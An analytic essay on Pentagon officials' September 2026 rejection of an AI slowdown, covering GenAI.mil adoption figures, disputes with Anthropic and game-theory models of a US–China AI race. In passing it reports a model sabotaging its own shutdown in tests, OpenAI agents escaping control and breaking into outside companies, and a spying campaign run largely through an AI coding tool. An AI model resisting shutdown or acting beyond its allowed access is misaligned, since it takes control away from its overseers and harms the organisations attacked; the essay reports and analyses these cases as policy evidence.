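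The claim looks difficult on the public record alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that plaintiffs must put forward facts suggesting an actual agreement. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law or policy, even one that would limit competition, and Amodei had addressed much of his plan to governments. The plaintiffs can point to the sequence of endorsements within nine hours, which paddo describes as a coordinated launch. But a coordinated launch would not by itself show that the companies had agreed on how fast to train models, and Musk's three-word endorsement is weak evidence of such an agreement.

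The suit could discourage a slowdown even if it failed, because it gave company lawyers a concrete reason to keep their chief executives from discussing the pace of AI development with each other. When Stanley spoke five days later, the American companies had no joint slowdown in force, and they could not safely negotiate one without help from the government he worked for.

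## What Pentagon officials said in September 2026

Pentagon officials responded to the calls for a slowdown from 9 to 23 September. Stanley and his superior, Emil Michael, spoke first, before Amodei published his essay, and were reacting only to the workers' appeal and Coxon's resignation. Stanley spoke again, as did Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, after the heads of leading AI companies had backed a slower pace. By then, concern about catastrophic risks had also put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

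### Stanley on America's allies, 9 September

Stanley spoke at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington on 9 September, hours after Coxon's first post. He discussed the other members of NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "They don't have the resources that we do," he said, adding that they also lacked the United States' experience and scale. He said his office was helping them avoid some of the mistakes the Pentagon had made in building its own AI.

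The Pentagon had committed roughly $800 million to contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and earlier in 2026 it signed agreements with seven AI companies for classified systems. No European defence ministry has an AI budget of that size, according to TNW's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026), and Europe has no frontier companies comparable to the American ones.

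TNW still thought Stanley had left out that European governments and defence companies want their own technology because they regard dependence on American systems as a strategic weakness. An American official who tells them they cannot keep up is also making a case for buying American. Ukraine, with a fraction of the Five Eyes' resources, has had considerable success with cheap autonomous systems that it improves every few weeks. That is good evidence that an army can gain a lot from AI without the largest models, but weaker evidence about intelligence analysis or hacking, where the newest models have mattered more.

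Stanley does not seem to have mentioned a slowdown that day, but his remarks about the allies are relevant to one. In the second step of Amodei's plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree to limit their pace. If Stanley was right about the allies, nearly all of those companies are American, and the allies could not make up for any ground the United States lost.

### Michael on Coxon's warning, 10 September

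The next day, Michael discussed Coxon's posts at a defence industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" in which AI puts 40% of Americans out of work and destroys humanity. He attributed this to fear of data centres and fear of change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet".

Michael was diagnosing Coxon's readers more than replying to Coxon. Coxon had claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Michael grouped that claim with worries about jobs and data centres, which many people hold for quite different reasons. In the remarks that Claims Journal carried, he did not dispute the forecast or discuss the July incidents, in which models had broken into outside companies.

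Michael said that the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government would help contain the harms. His view of the market is hard to reconcile with the account of Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who thought commercial pressure was a large part of why companies kept building despite their fears. Collaboration across the industry is closer to what Amodei proposed two days later. Michael presumably had something looser in mind than an agreement on pace, but he objected that week to the alarm and did not reject cooperation between companies on safety.

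Michael, a former senior executive at Uber, had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, and they had ended badly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in February over who decides what the military may do with a commercial model. Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance, one of the two uses he wanted to exclude, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued in California and Washington. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was retaliation and struck it down. Michael accused Anthropic of having "forum-shopped" for a friendly court and called the Washington case, then undecided, "more important". On 25 September the appeals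 court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. The work done through Palantir, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months earlier. This was a large change, because Central Command had used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). It suggests that the Pentagon can replace one leading supplier within months as long as others sell something comparable. Michael did not say whether the 90% included the NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos.

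Other parts of the government had resolved their differences with Anthropic by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the earlier trouble a "kerfuffle". Michael said he was glad Anthropic had fixed its issues with the rest of the government, but that the Pentagon's needs were different.

The feud with Anthropic can't fully explain the Pentagon's hostility to a slowdown, even though Amodei wrote the best-known proposal and Coxon had just left his company. Sherman had rejected a pause in 2023, when the Pentagon had no quarrel with Anthropic. By September 2026, the Pentagon's preferred suppliers also supported a slowdown. On 31 August, the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the expansion as part of a push to get AI into everyday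 military work. Within weeks, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who run the companies and the Google laboratory behind those models, had all backed a slower pace, so Stanley was disagreeing with the makers of every model family on his own platform when he rejected a slowdown on 23 September.

### Meink, Trump and the critics in Congress

Troy Meink, the civilian head of the Air Force, spoke to Politico in the days after Amodei's essay. Népszava, which summarised the interview on 17 September, reported that he said winning the AI race was probably one of the most important things the United States has to achieve, for both military and economic reasons. He called it a race the country could not lose.

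Meink meant that the United States must not lose the race, but he did not define losing. The country could lose by having weaker models than China, by adopting good models more slowly, or by deploying something it could not control. Only the first is clearly a reason against slower development. In the article, the Pentagon argues more generally that a slower pace would give America's adversaries a chance to gain ground, which is almost the same reason Sherman gave in 2023.

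President Trump agreed with the Pentagon and regarded the fears as unfounded because he believed advanced AI would remain under human control. This is a stronger claim than anything Michael or Meink made. They could accept that the danger is real and still argue that falling behind China is worse. Trump's position holds only if the danger is small, but OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents only two months earlier. In his June memorandum, he had told agencies to prioritise research on making AI more controllable, which suggests the problem was not yet solved.

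The Speaker of the House of Representatives had meanwhile warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead, according to the AFP story *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (Digital Journal, 2026). By saying "too sharply", he left more room for restraint than Trump and Meink did.

Three members of Congress took the other side, though for different reasons:

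- Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, was concerned with the Pentagon's own exposure. An AI that escapes control, breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation, he argued. He thought the department could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility.
- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had wanted slower AI development for a long time, mainly because he feared it would eliminate a large number of jobs. Other members had since joined him.
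- Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, asked Congress that week to pass a new AI law without delay. It would introduce new review procedures and require human judgement to stay at the centre of decisions by autonomous systems.

Blumenthal's point is the most awkward for the Pentagon because it does not depend on any view about China. Even an official who wants the best models as soon as they exist still owes Congress an explanation of what happens when one goes wrong on a military network. The Pentagon would probably reply that the June memorandum already requires agencies to test the systems they adopt. Blumenthal complained that the department had so far avoided the work, so that reply would satisfy him only if the department took it on.

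In the arguments Népszava gives, none of the three addressed the claim that adversaries would gain ground. Sanders's concern about jobs is a reason to slow down whatever China does, but someone who puts military rivalry first will give it less weight. Jeffries was asking for rules, which companies could follow without slowing the training of their models. All of this criticism came before 23 September, so it was directed at the position of Meink and the department in general, not at Stanley's remark.

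### DefenseTalks, 22 September

On Tuesday 22 September Stanley and James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, spoke at DefenseTalks, a conference run by the trade outlet DefenseScoop. Stanley said the department was rethinking how it brings in AI agents and maps out the work they do. "AI is getting put into everything," he said. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity."

Stanley said neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough computing capacity. Companies need many chips to train a model and more to run it. Running a model is called inference, and its cost grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Agents add to that cost because they may call a model many times in one job. Stanley wanted the department to be "more deliberate" and to choose models of the right size and scope for each purpose, which would lower the cost of inference. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million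 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes him at some length.

This was a practical concern from an official who runs a platform, and it was consistent with his testimony in May and his declaration in the xAI case. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the armed forces always need the newest and largest model. If most tasks on GenAI.mil need only a small model, a delay in the next frontier model would affect those users very little. Slower training might ease the shortage for a while, since training and inference use many of the same chips, though companies would not necessarily give the spare capacity to the Pentagon.

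Mazol instead emphasised that the department would "proliferate" frontier models beyond the unclassified network on which GenAI.mil runs, to the secret network (SIPR), the top secret one (JWICS) and the special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. He contrasted this with the period before GenAI.mil, when the department relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. That change explains much of the Pentagon's attitude to a slowdown. While its staff used home-made models, AI companies' decisions about the pace of training hardly affected them. By September 2026 they were using those companies' products, and the department planned to extend them to its most secret work.

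### "Unilateral disarmament", 23 September

Graham reported Stanley's best-known remark late the next evening, Washington time. The only established words are "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," which Graham presents as Stanley's response to calls for a slowdown in AI development. The venue, the question put to Stanley, and anything he said in the same remarks about China or American dominance remain unconfirmed. No recording or transcript has come to light.

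That limits what anyone can conclude from the sentence. Stanley named no proposal in it, and there were several by 23 September. He may have meant Amodei's, which had drawn the most attention, or the possible ban on improving models that Coxon raised, or Sanders's plan for a pause required by law. He may also have been speaking of slowdowns in general, as officials often do when answering questions from the audience.

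Stanley's sentence, read literally, is also narrower than Meink's. Meink spoke of a race that the United States must not lose, and someone who thinks in those terms may distrust any limit, including one that China accepts. Stanley objected to *unilateral* disarmament, and his six words do not rule out a slowdown that both countries accept. He may have chosen the adjective with that in mind, or only because the phrase is familiar in Washington.

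Pope Leo XIV had also used the word "disarmament" about AI, but as something to be desired. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, which builds defence models with the German firm Helsing, gave him an answer similar to the one Stanley later gave Americans who wanted to slow AI. Mensch said that as long as adversaries were threatening, "we do need to have our own capabilities". TNW reported the exchange in its story about Michael. Mensch's argument is more complete because he states that others pose a threat, which Stanley only assumes. But Mensch was defending having military AI at all, and few of the people calling for a slower pace wanted the Pentagon to give up what it had.

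Neither Amodei, Altman, Coxon nor any member of Congress appears to have replied directly to Stanley. This may be because his sentence was published late at night in the trade press, under a headline about something else, and his superiors had been saying similar things for two weeks.

### Two million users in a week

Stanley said more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week. The day before, Mazol had said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel "have used" it. Weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so the two officials were either counting different things or using figures from different dates.

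The earlier figures help somewhat. War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced more than a million "unique users", counting each person once, two months after the platform opened. In June, Michael said 1.5 million personnel were using it (DefenseScoop, 2026). Later that month, the Department of War (2026) gave a total of more than 1.6 million when it announced that it would move its GAMECHANGER tool to the platform. Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

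| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Unique users since opening | War Department |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Users | Stanley's testimony to Congress |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Personnel using the platform | Michael, in DefenseScoop |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who have used it | Department of War |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
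| 22 September | 1.7 million | Personnel who have used it | Mazol, in Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Mazol, in Harper |
| 23 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Stanley, in Graham |

Mazol's total is almost the same as the one from early July. Either growth stopped over the summer, despite the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok, or he was repeating an old number, which seems more likely. The platform gained about 700,000 users between February and July. At that average rate, it would have had roughly 2.1 million by the third week of September, so a running total of just over 2 million would be unsurprising.

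A weekly figure of that size would mean that about two-thirds of a workforce of 3 million had opened the platform within seven days, and that almost everyone who had ever tried it had used it that week. The count may cover log-ins rather than people, or may count people twice if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT. It may also include contractors, who can use the platform but may not be part of Mazol's 3 million. Until the Pentagon explains its method, Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users, about a sixth of the workforce, is a better guide to how much the staff depend on GenAI.mil.

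Officials have also been imprecise about other numbers. Michael dated the starting figure of 80,000 AI users to December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, while Mazol dated it to the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. Michael's date makes the growth look far faster. Stanley told Congress in May that staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents, and in June the department spoke of "hundreds of thousands". Some of that increase may be real growth, and some may come from counting every agent ever made, including those nobody used more than once.

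Even an accurate figure would measure adoption, mostly in offices. DefenseScoop describes the platform as a way to reduce drudge work and gives the example of an Army contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas. The Maven Smart System, which is much closer to combat, has more than 100,000 users, according to another of Harper's reports from DefenseTalks.

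## Whether a slowdown amounts to unilateral disarmament

Stanley gave a conclusion in six words and no argument for it. Other officials and several writers on strategy have supplied the reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. Frontier AI gives the country that leads in it a decisive military advantage.
2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
3. A country that loses this advantage cannot regain it in time.
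4. The danger of carrying on at full speed is smaller than the danger of falling behind.

If all four claims are true, an American slowdown would have much the same effect as giving up weapons and getting nothing in return. People who favour a slowdown mostly reject the claim about relative danger, and some also doubt the other three.

### How well the premises hold up

The war with Iran is the best public evidence that AI matters in combat. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That was a large gain, but Iran was a much weaker opponent, so the war does not show that a model a few months better than China's would decide a conflict with China.

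Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that would make Washington want to race also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) would give one country a decisive advantage over the other, the country about to lose has a strong reason to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that country to sabotage its rival's AI projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Officials could make the more modest claim that better AI is useful in war. That is easy to defend, but then a delay is a disadvantage to weigh against others, and "disarmament" is too strong a word for it.

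The claim that China would carry on regardless is older than Stanley's argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the passage in order to dispute it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It concluded that a ban in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Nobody had tested the prediction by September 2026, because the American companies had never slowed down together.

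How much ground a leader loses by slowing down depends on how the follower catches up. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can harvest the logic of the public models underlying Pentagon systems without breaking into those systems. If so, part of China's progress comes from American progress and would slow down if American progress did. Gan (2026) models this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each month, the follower closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, plus a certain amount through its own research. When the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. In Gan's calibration, which he calls illustrative, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs twelve months, not six, to catch up once the leader stops.

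A defender of the premise can answer that AI research speeds up as AI takes it over. In Gan's own calibration, research at the end of the period he studies runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. A country that fell behind just before such an acceleration might never catch up, even though the same gap would have been harmless a year earlier. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its systems more resilient and prepare counters to an adversary's AI, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. If that worked, the country could survive a period in second place.

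The ranking of dangers gets the least argument. In January, Hegseth simply told his department to treat slowness as worse than imperfect alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That is a plausible account of how people in a race think, but it doesn't show that they would be right.

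### The case against trusting an agreement

The fullest published defence of the Pentagon's position is Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), which came out ten weeks before Stanley spoke. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank on nuclear strategy and deterrence. They go further than Stanley because they object even to restraint that both countries have promised.

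Their main argument is that American courts and regulators would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies did not. A mutual agreement would then bind only the United States in practice. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They conclude that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat.

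They also think inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". A country's strength in AI depends on computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and they hold that no inspection or ceiling can limit any of these. They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead.

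The historical evidence they offer is mixed. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other powers knew about it and lacked the will to enforce the treaty. Enforcing an AI slowdown would be much easier, because Britain and France would have had to risk a war, while the United States would only have to start training again. Their Soviet example is stronger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret germ weapons programme. But that treaty had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, and under it the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

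Their two recommendations are also in tension. They cite estimates that control of chips and chipmaking could hold China back for five to ten years. If the controls work that well, the United States has room to slow down somewhat. If China can get around them, as their own examples of smuggled servers and cloud access suggest, speed becomes more urgent, but the policy they prefer is also much weaker.

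More surprisingly, Dodge and Hochberg report evidence of the danger but leave it out of the comparison. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. They take this as a reason to control the technology's spread, but never ask whether the United States should therefore build the next model more slowly. The paper came out on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped.

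### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how much depends on the danger. Two states each choose to race or to slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

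If racing can cause an accident that hurts both states equally, wherever it starts, then each state's payoff falls by *e* when only one of them races and by *f* when both do.

| This state | The other state | No accident cost | *e* = 2, *f* = 2 | *e* = 2, *f* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
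| Races | Races | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Best choice | | Race, whatever the other does | Do the same as the other | Slow, whatever the other does |

When both costs are 2, a state does best by slowing down if its rival slows down (3 rather than 2) and by racing if its rival races (0 rather than −1). Each state therefore needs to be sure that the other will slow down before doing so itself. If the cost when both race rises to 4, a state should slow down even if its rival races, since −1 is better than −2.

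Even a large danger does not by itself justify slowing alone. If both costs are 100, a state facing a racing rival still does slightly better by racing, at −98 against −99, because it suffers the accident either way. Slowing alone makes sense only if *f* exceeds *e* by more than 1, meaning that the second racer adds enough danger to outweigh what it gains by keeping up.

President Trump's view fits the version of the table that leaves out accidents, since he thinks advanced AI will stay under human control. Meink's probably does too, since he talked only about winning. Dodge and Hochberg would say that China would only pretend to slow down, so the two countries cannot get 3 each and Washington has to choose between payoffs of 1 and 2. The workers, Altman and Hassabis all wanted an international approach, and they seem to think that slowing down is worthwhile if others join in. Amodei's view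 is similar, though he would also use export controls to change what China can gain by racing. Coxon comes nearest to thinking that the United States should stop regardless of what China does, but even he raised a ban as a way to prevent a global race. Sanders does not fit the table well, because he was mainly worried about job losses, which would not fall equally on both countries.

Stanley is right if there is no accident cost, or if the cost is the same whether one state races or two. In the second case, he could reject a unilateral slowdown and still want a mutual one. He is wrong only if a second racer raises the cost substantially. The two governments may also estimate the cost differently. Suppose Washington puts it at 2 with one racer and 4 with two, while Beijing puts it at zero. China then races and the United States slows down. This slowdown is unilateral, but by Washington's own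 estimate it is still better than racing.

There are reasons to think that the United States would add a lot of danger by racing alongside China. It is ahead and would reach dangerous capabilities first, and its research helps China to follow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. This means that China's speed is partly a response to America's, though it does not follow that China would stop if America held back.

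In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries go at full speed. A twelve-month pause reduces it to 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its programme. If the second country also carries on to the end, even a two-year pause by both leaves the chance at 79%. Gan also finds that some domestic rules raise the global risk when the rival keeps racing, because they slow the leader late, when its models are most powerful and the follower can catch up.

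### Published models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Being careful slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of care, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

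If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a level of care equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which means taking every precaution. With a maximum capability of 1, two teams at full enmity choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At half that enmity, they take every precaution. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. In this model, hostility is therefore dangerous in itself, and officials who call a rival's success intolerable are describing the conditions under which teams take the fewest precautions.

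Armstrong and his co-authors were also surprised to find that information can increase the danger. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The added danger comes from knowing how strong the teams are, whereas inspectors would check whether a country was keeping a promise. No team in the model makes a promise, so the result is not an argument against inspections.

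*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, has a model closer to the worked example. Two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and each proceeds at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A*, and the other gets the smaller amount *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half.

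Accelerating while the rival holds back is then worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* more than holding back too. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, this is 2 − *c*. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, they are in a coordination game, in which each will hold back as long as the other does. But once the rival has accelerated, *c* no longer affects the decision, because the country bears it either way. Holding back alone is therefore never the best choice in the one-round version. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a very large danger need not stop a race, since a loss that everyone shares cancels out of each side's calculation.

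The cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and her co-authors list a higher risk when both countries accelerate as one possible extension of their model, and say it would change the game. The worked example in which slowing alone is the better choice includes this higher risk. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also of RAND, extends his model to risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

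Roussel and colleagues let the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the gain from winning safely, and sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, each country races whatever the other does. In Trust, each will pause if the other does. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. These three worlds correspond to the three versions of the worked example. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind it races, which is what Stanley seems to fear.

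Their formulas compare the harm from losing control with the value of a safe win, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two equally capable countries compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty about the technology, a joint pause is stable once the harm is about 1.6 times the value of winning, but pausing while the rival races makes sense only at about 8.9 times. A lead makes pausing alone much easier to justify. A country with an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy should pause alone at about 1.4 times, while its rival will not join it below 3.6.

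Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that the room for a pause currently looks limited. They also make the generous assumption that a pause is completely safe.

The day after Stanley's remark, two economists published a model in which the players can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever, provided the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development, and *α* − *β* is how fast each firm's profits grow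 when both race. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development and profits would grow by 10% a year, the threshold is a danger of 5% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only outcome when it is high. At levels in between, either can happen. In the restrained outcome, a firm that is ahead goes as far beyond the safety level as suits it and then stops, while the other firm keeps racing to catch up. The leader thus pauses unilaterally, purely out of self-interest. These firms care only about profits, so a government that also cared about deaths would have more reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the results don't establish anything about governments.

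The models disagree mostly because they use different values for winning and surviving. Gan includes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. He still gets a prisoner's dilemma because he values strategic control at 4 and everything else about survival at 1, numbers he says no evidence guides. If survival is valued at 10 and his other figures are unchanged, holding back is better whatever the rival does. It scores 10.6, against 10.4 for racing, if the rival holds back, and 7.8 against 6.4 if the rival races. So the claim that falling behind is the greater danger is largely a judgement about how much risk to its survival a country should accept for the sake of control.

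### Many proposals are mutual or conditional

Most of the proposals that Stanley might have had in mind were international or conditional, so "unilateral" is the wrong word for them. Dodge and Hochberg think any agreement with Beijing becomes unilateral as soon as it is signed, but that is a claim about China's conduct and about verification, and officials would have to defend it as such. The claim is also too sweeping if it means that Beijing accepts no limits. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, although that commitment does not limit the pace of development.

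The charge of unilateral disarmament fits better when American companies slow down before Washington negotiates with Beijing. Washington would then have less to offer in the talks, which is the objection Aneurin Bevan raised to Britain giving up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. A slowdown that lapses after a fixed period unless China joins would largely avoid this problem, though companies and officials would have to be willing to let it lapse.

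### Slower development need not mean slower adoption

A company can slow the training of its next model without slowing the Pentagon's adoption of the current one. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a technology, not on who fields the most advanced system first. They report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and made no statement about their status. In May it had expanded the list of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding the staff or testing capacity to match. A slowdown in new models could give it time to catch up.

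The Pentagon's best reply is to point to Mythos, because no amount of training staff to use older models would have matched its skill at finding software flaws. Whether a slowdown amounts to disarmament therefore probably depends on the task. The armed forces are still far from making full use of the models they have for paperwork, logistics and most intelligence analysis, but a new model can matter within weeks for hacking and cyber defence.

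The models of AI races are little help here. Abraham and her co-authors combine the gains from development and adoption into one number, and suggest separating them in later work. They cite signs that the United States concentrates on developing frontier models and China on putting them to wide use. If that is right, slowing development alone would not hinder China's focus on adoption, but it would give the Pentagon time to catch up in adoption, which its former officials considered the real race.

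### A delay takes nothing away

After a year without new frontier models, the United States would still have every model, chip and weapon it had at the start. It could also resume development with chips that were ready for use, whereas a country that has dismantled its warheads needs years to rebuild them. In this respect, a slowdown is more like pausing weapons production than dismantling existing weapons.

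But military strength is relative. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, every other battleship became second-rate, even though none had lost any guns. Dodge and Hochberg give the modern example of Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, the oldest dating back 27 years. If a Chinese model had found them first, American forces would have been much less safe, even though they would still have had all their equipment.

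That is a good argument against a long, unconditional halt, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months by a country that is ahead, where the loss depends on how far the rival advances in the meantime.

### An unreliable system may be no advantage

A military gains little from a weapon its own people do not trust. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into service within 30 days can be self-defeating, because soldiers learn to avoid a system when nobody has worked out how it fails. The error rates they cite come from a test published in April 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The July break-ins are better evidence, because a military agent that strayed from its task in the same way could start a crisis.

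But unreliable tools can still be useful to an attacker. Dodge and Hochberg describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the break-ins worked. That success rate would be unacceptable for a bomber, but it may be enough for a spy agency. China might also accept accidents that American commanders would not.

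So more time for testing would improve American systems in the uses where a mistake kills people or widens a war, though it might make the US somewhat less effective at espionage and cyberattack. Military considerations alone justify delay for only part of the alignment problem. The rest of the case for delay rests on harm to everyone, which Pentagon officials have tended to leave out.

### Checking chips and data centres

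Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make. The chips sit in large data centres that draw as much power as a town. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on these facts. In it, the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only at audited sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends starting some of the groundwork immediately by tracking AI hardware, investing in ways to monitor chips and exchanging information with China about the locations of major data centres. The paper stresses that none of these steps is a halt. They would only make restraint possible later, which is close to what the workers asked for in July.

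Dodge and Hochberg call verification "almost impossible", in a part of their paper that they say Claude largely wrote. They are right that an inspector cannot tell from a row of chips whether a model is being used to write contracts or malware. But a slowdown in development would limit large training runs whatever the model is for, so the inspector would not need to know its use. Dodge and Hochberg also describe chips as one of the West's chokepoints. If Washington can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it is hard to see why it could not also count them.

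The smuggling cases are a more serious problem, since hidden chips could support a hidden project. So are better methods, which can improve a model without more hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments that do not trust each other could check limits on research itself. Such checks would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

Detection can deter cheating without being certain. In Gan's model, cheating stops being worthwhile once a country has about a 32% chance of being caught in time for the other to respond. The threat to respond has to be believable, and in his example it is, because the other country does better by restarting than by waiting. But at that level of detection, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. A defence official may find that hard to accept, even if the rival has no reason to cheat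 in the model.

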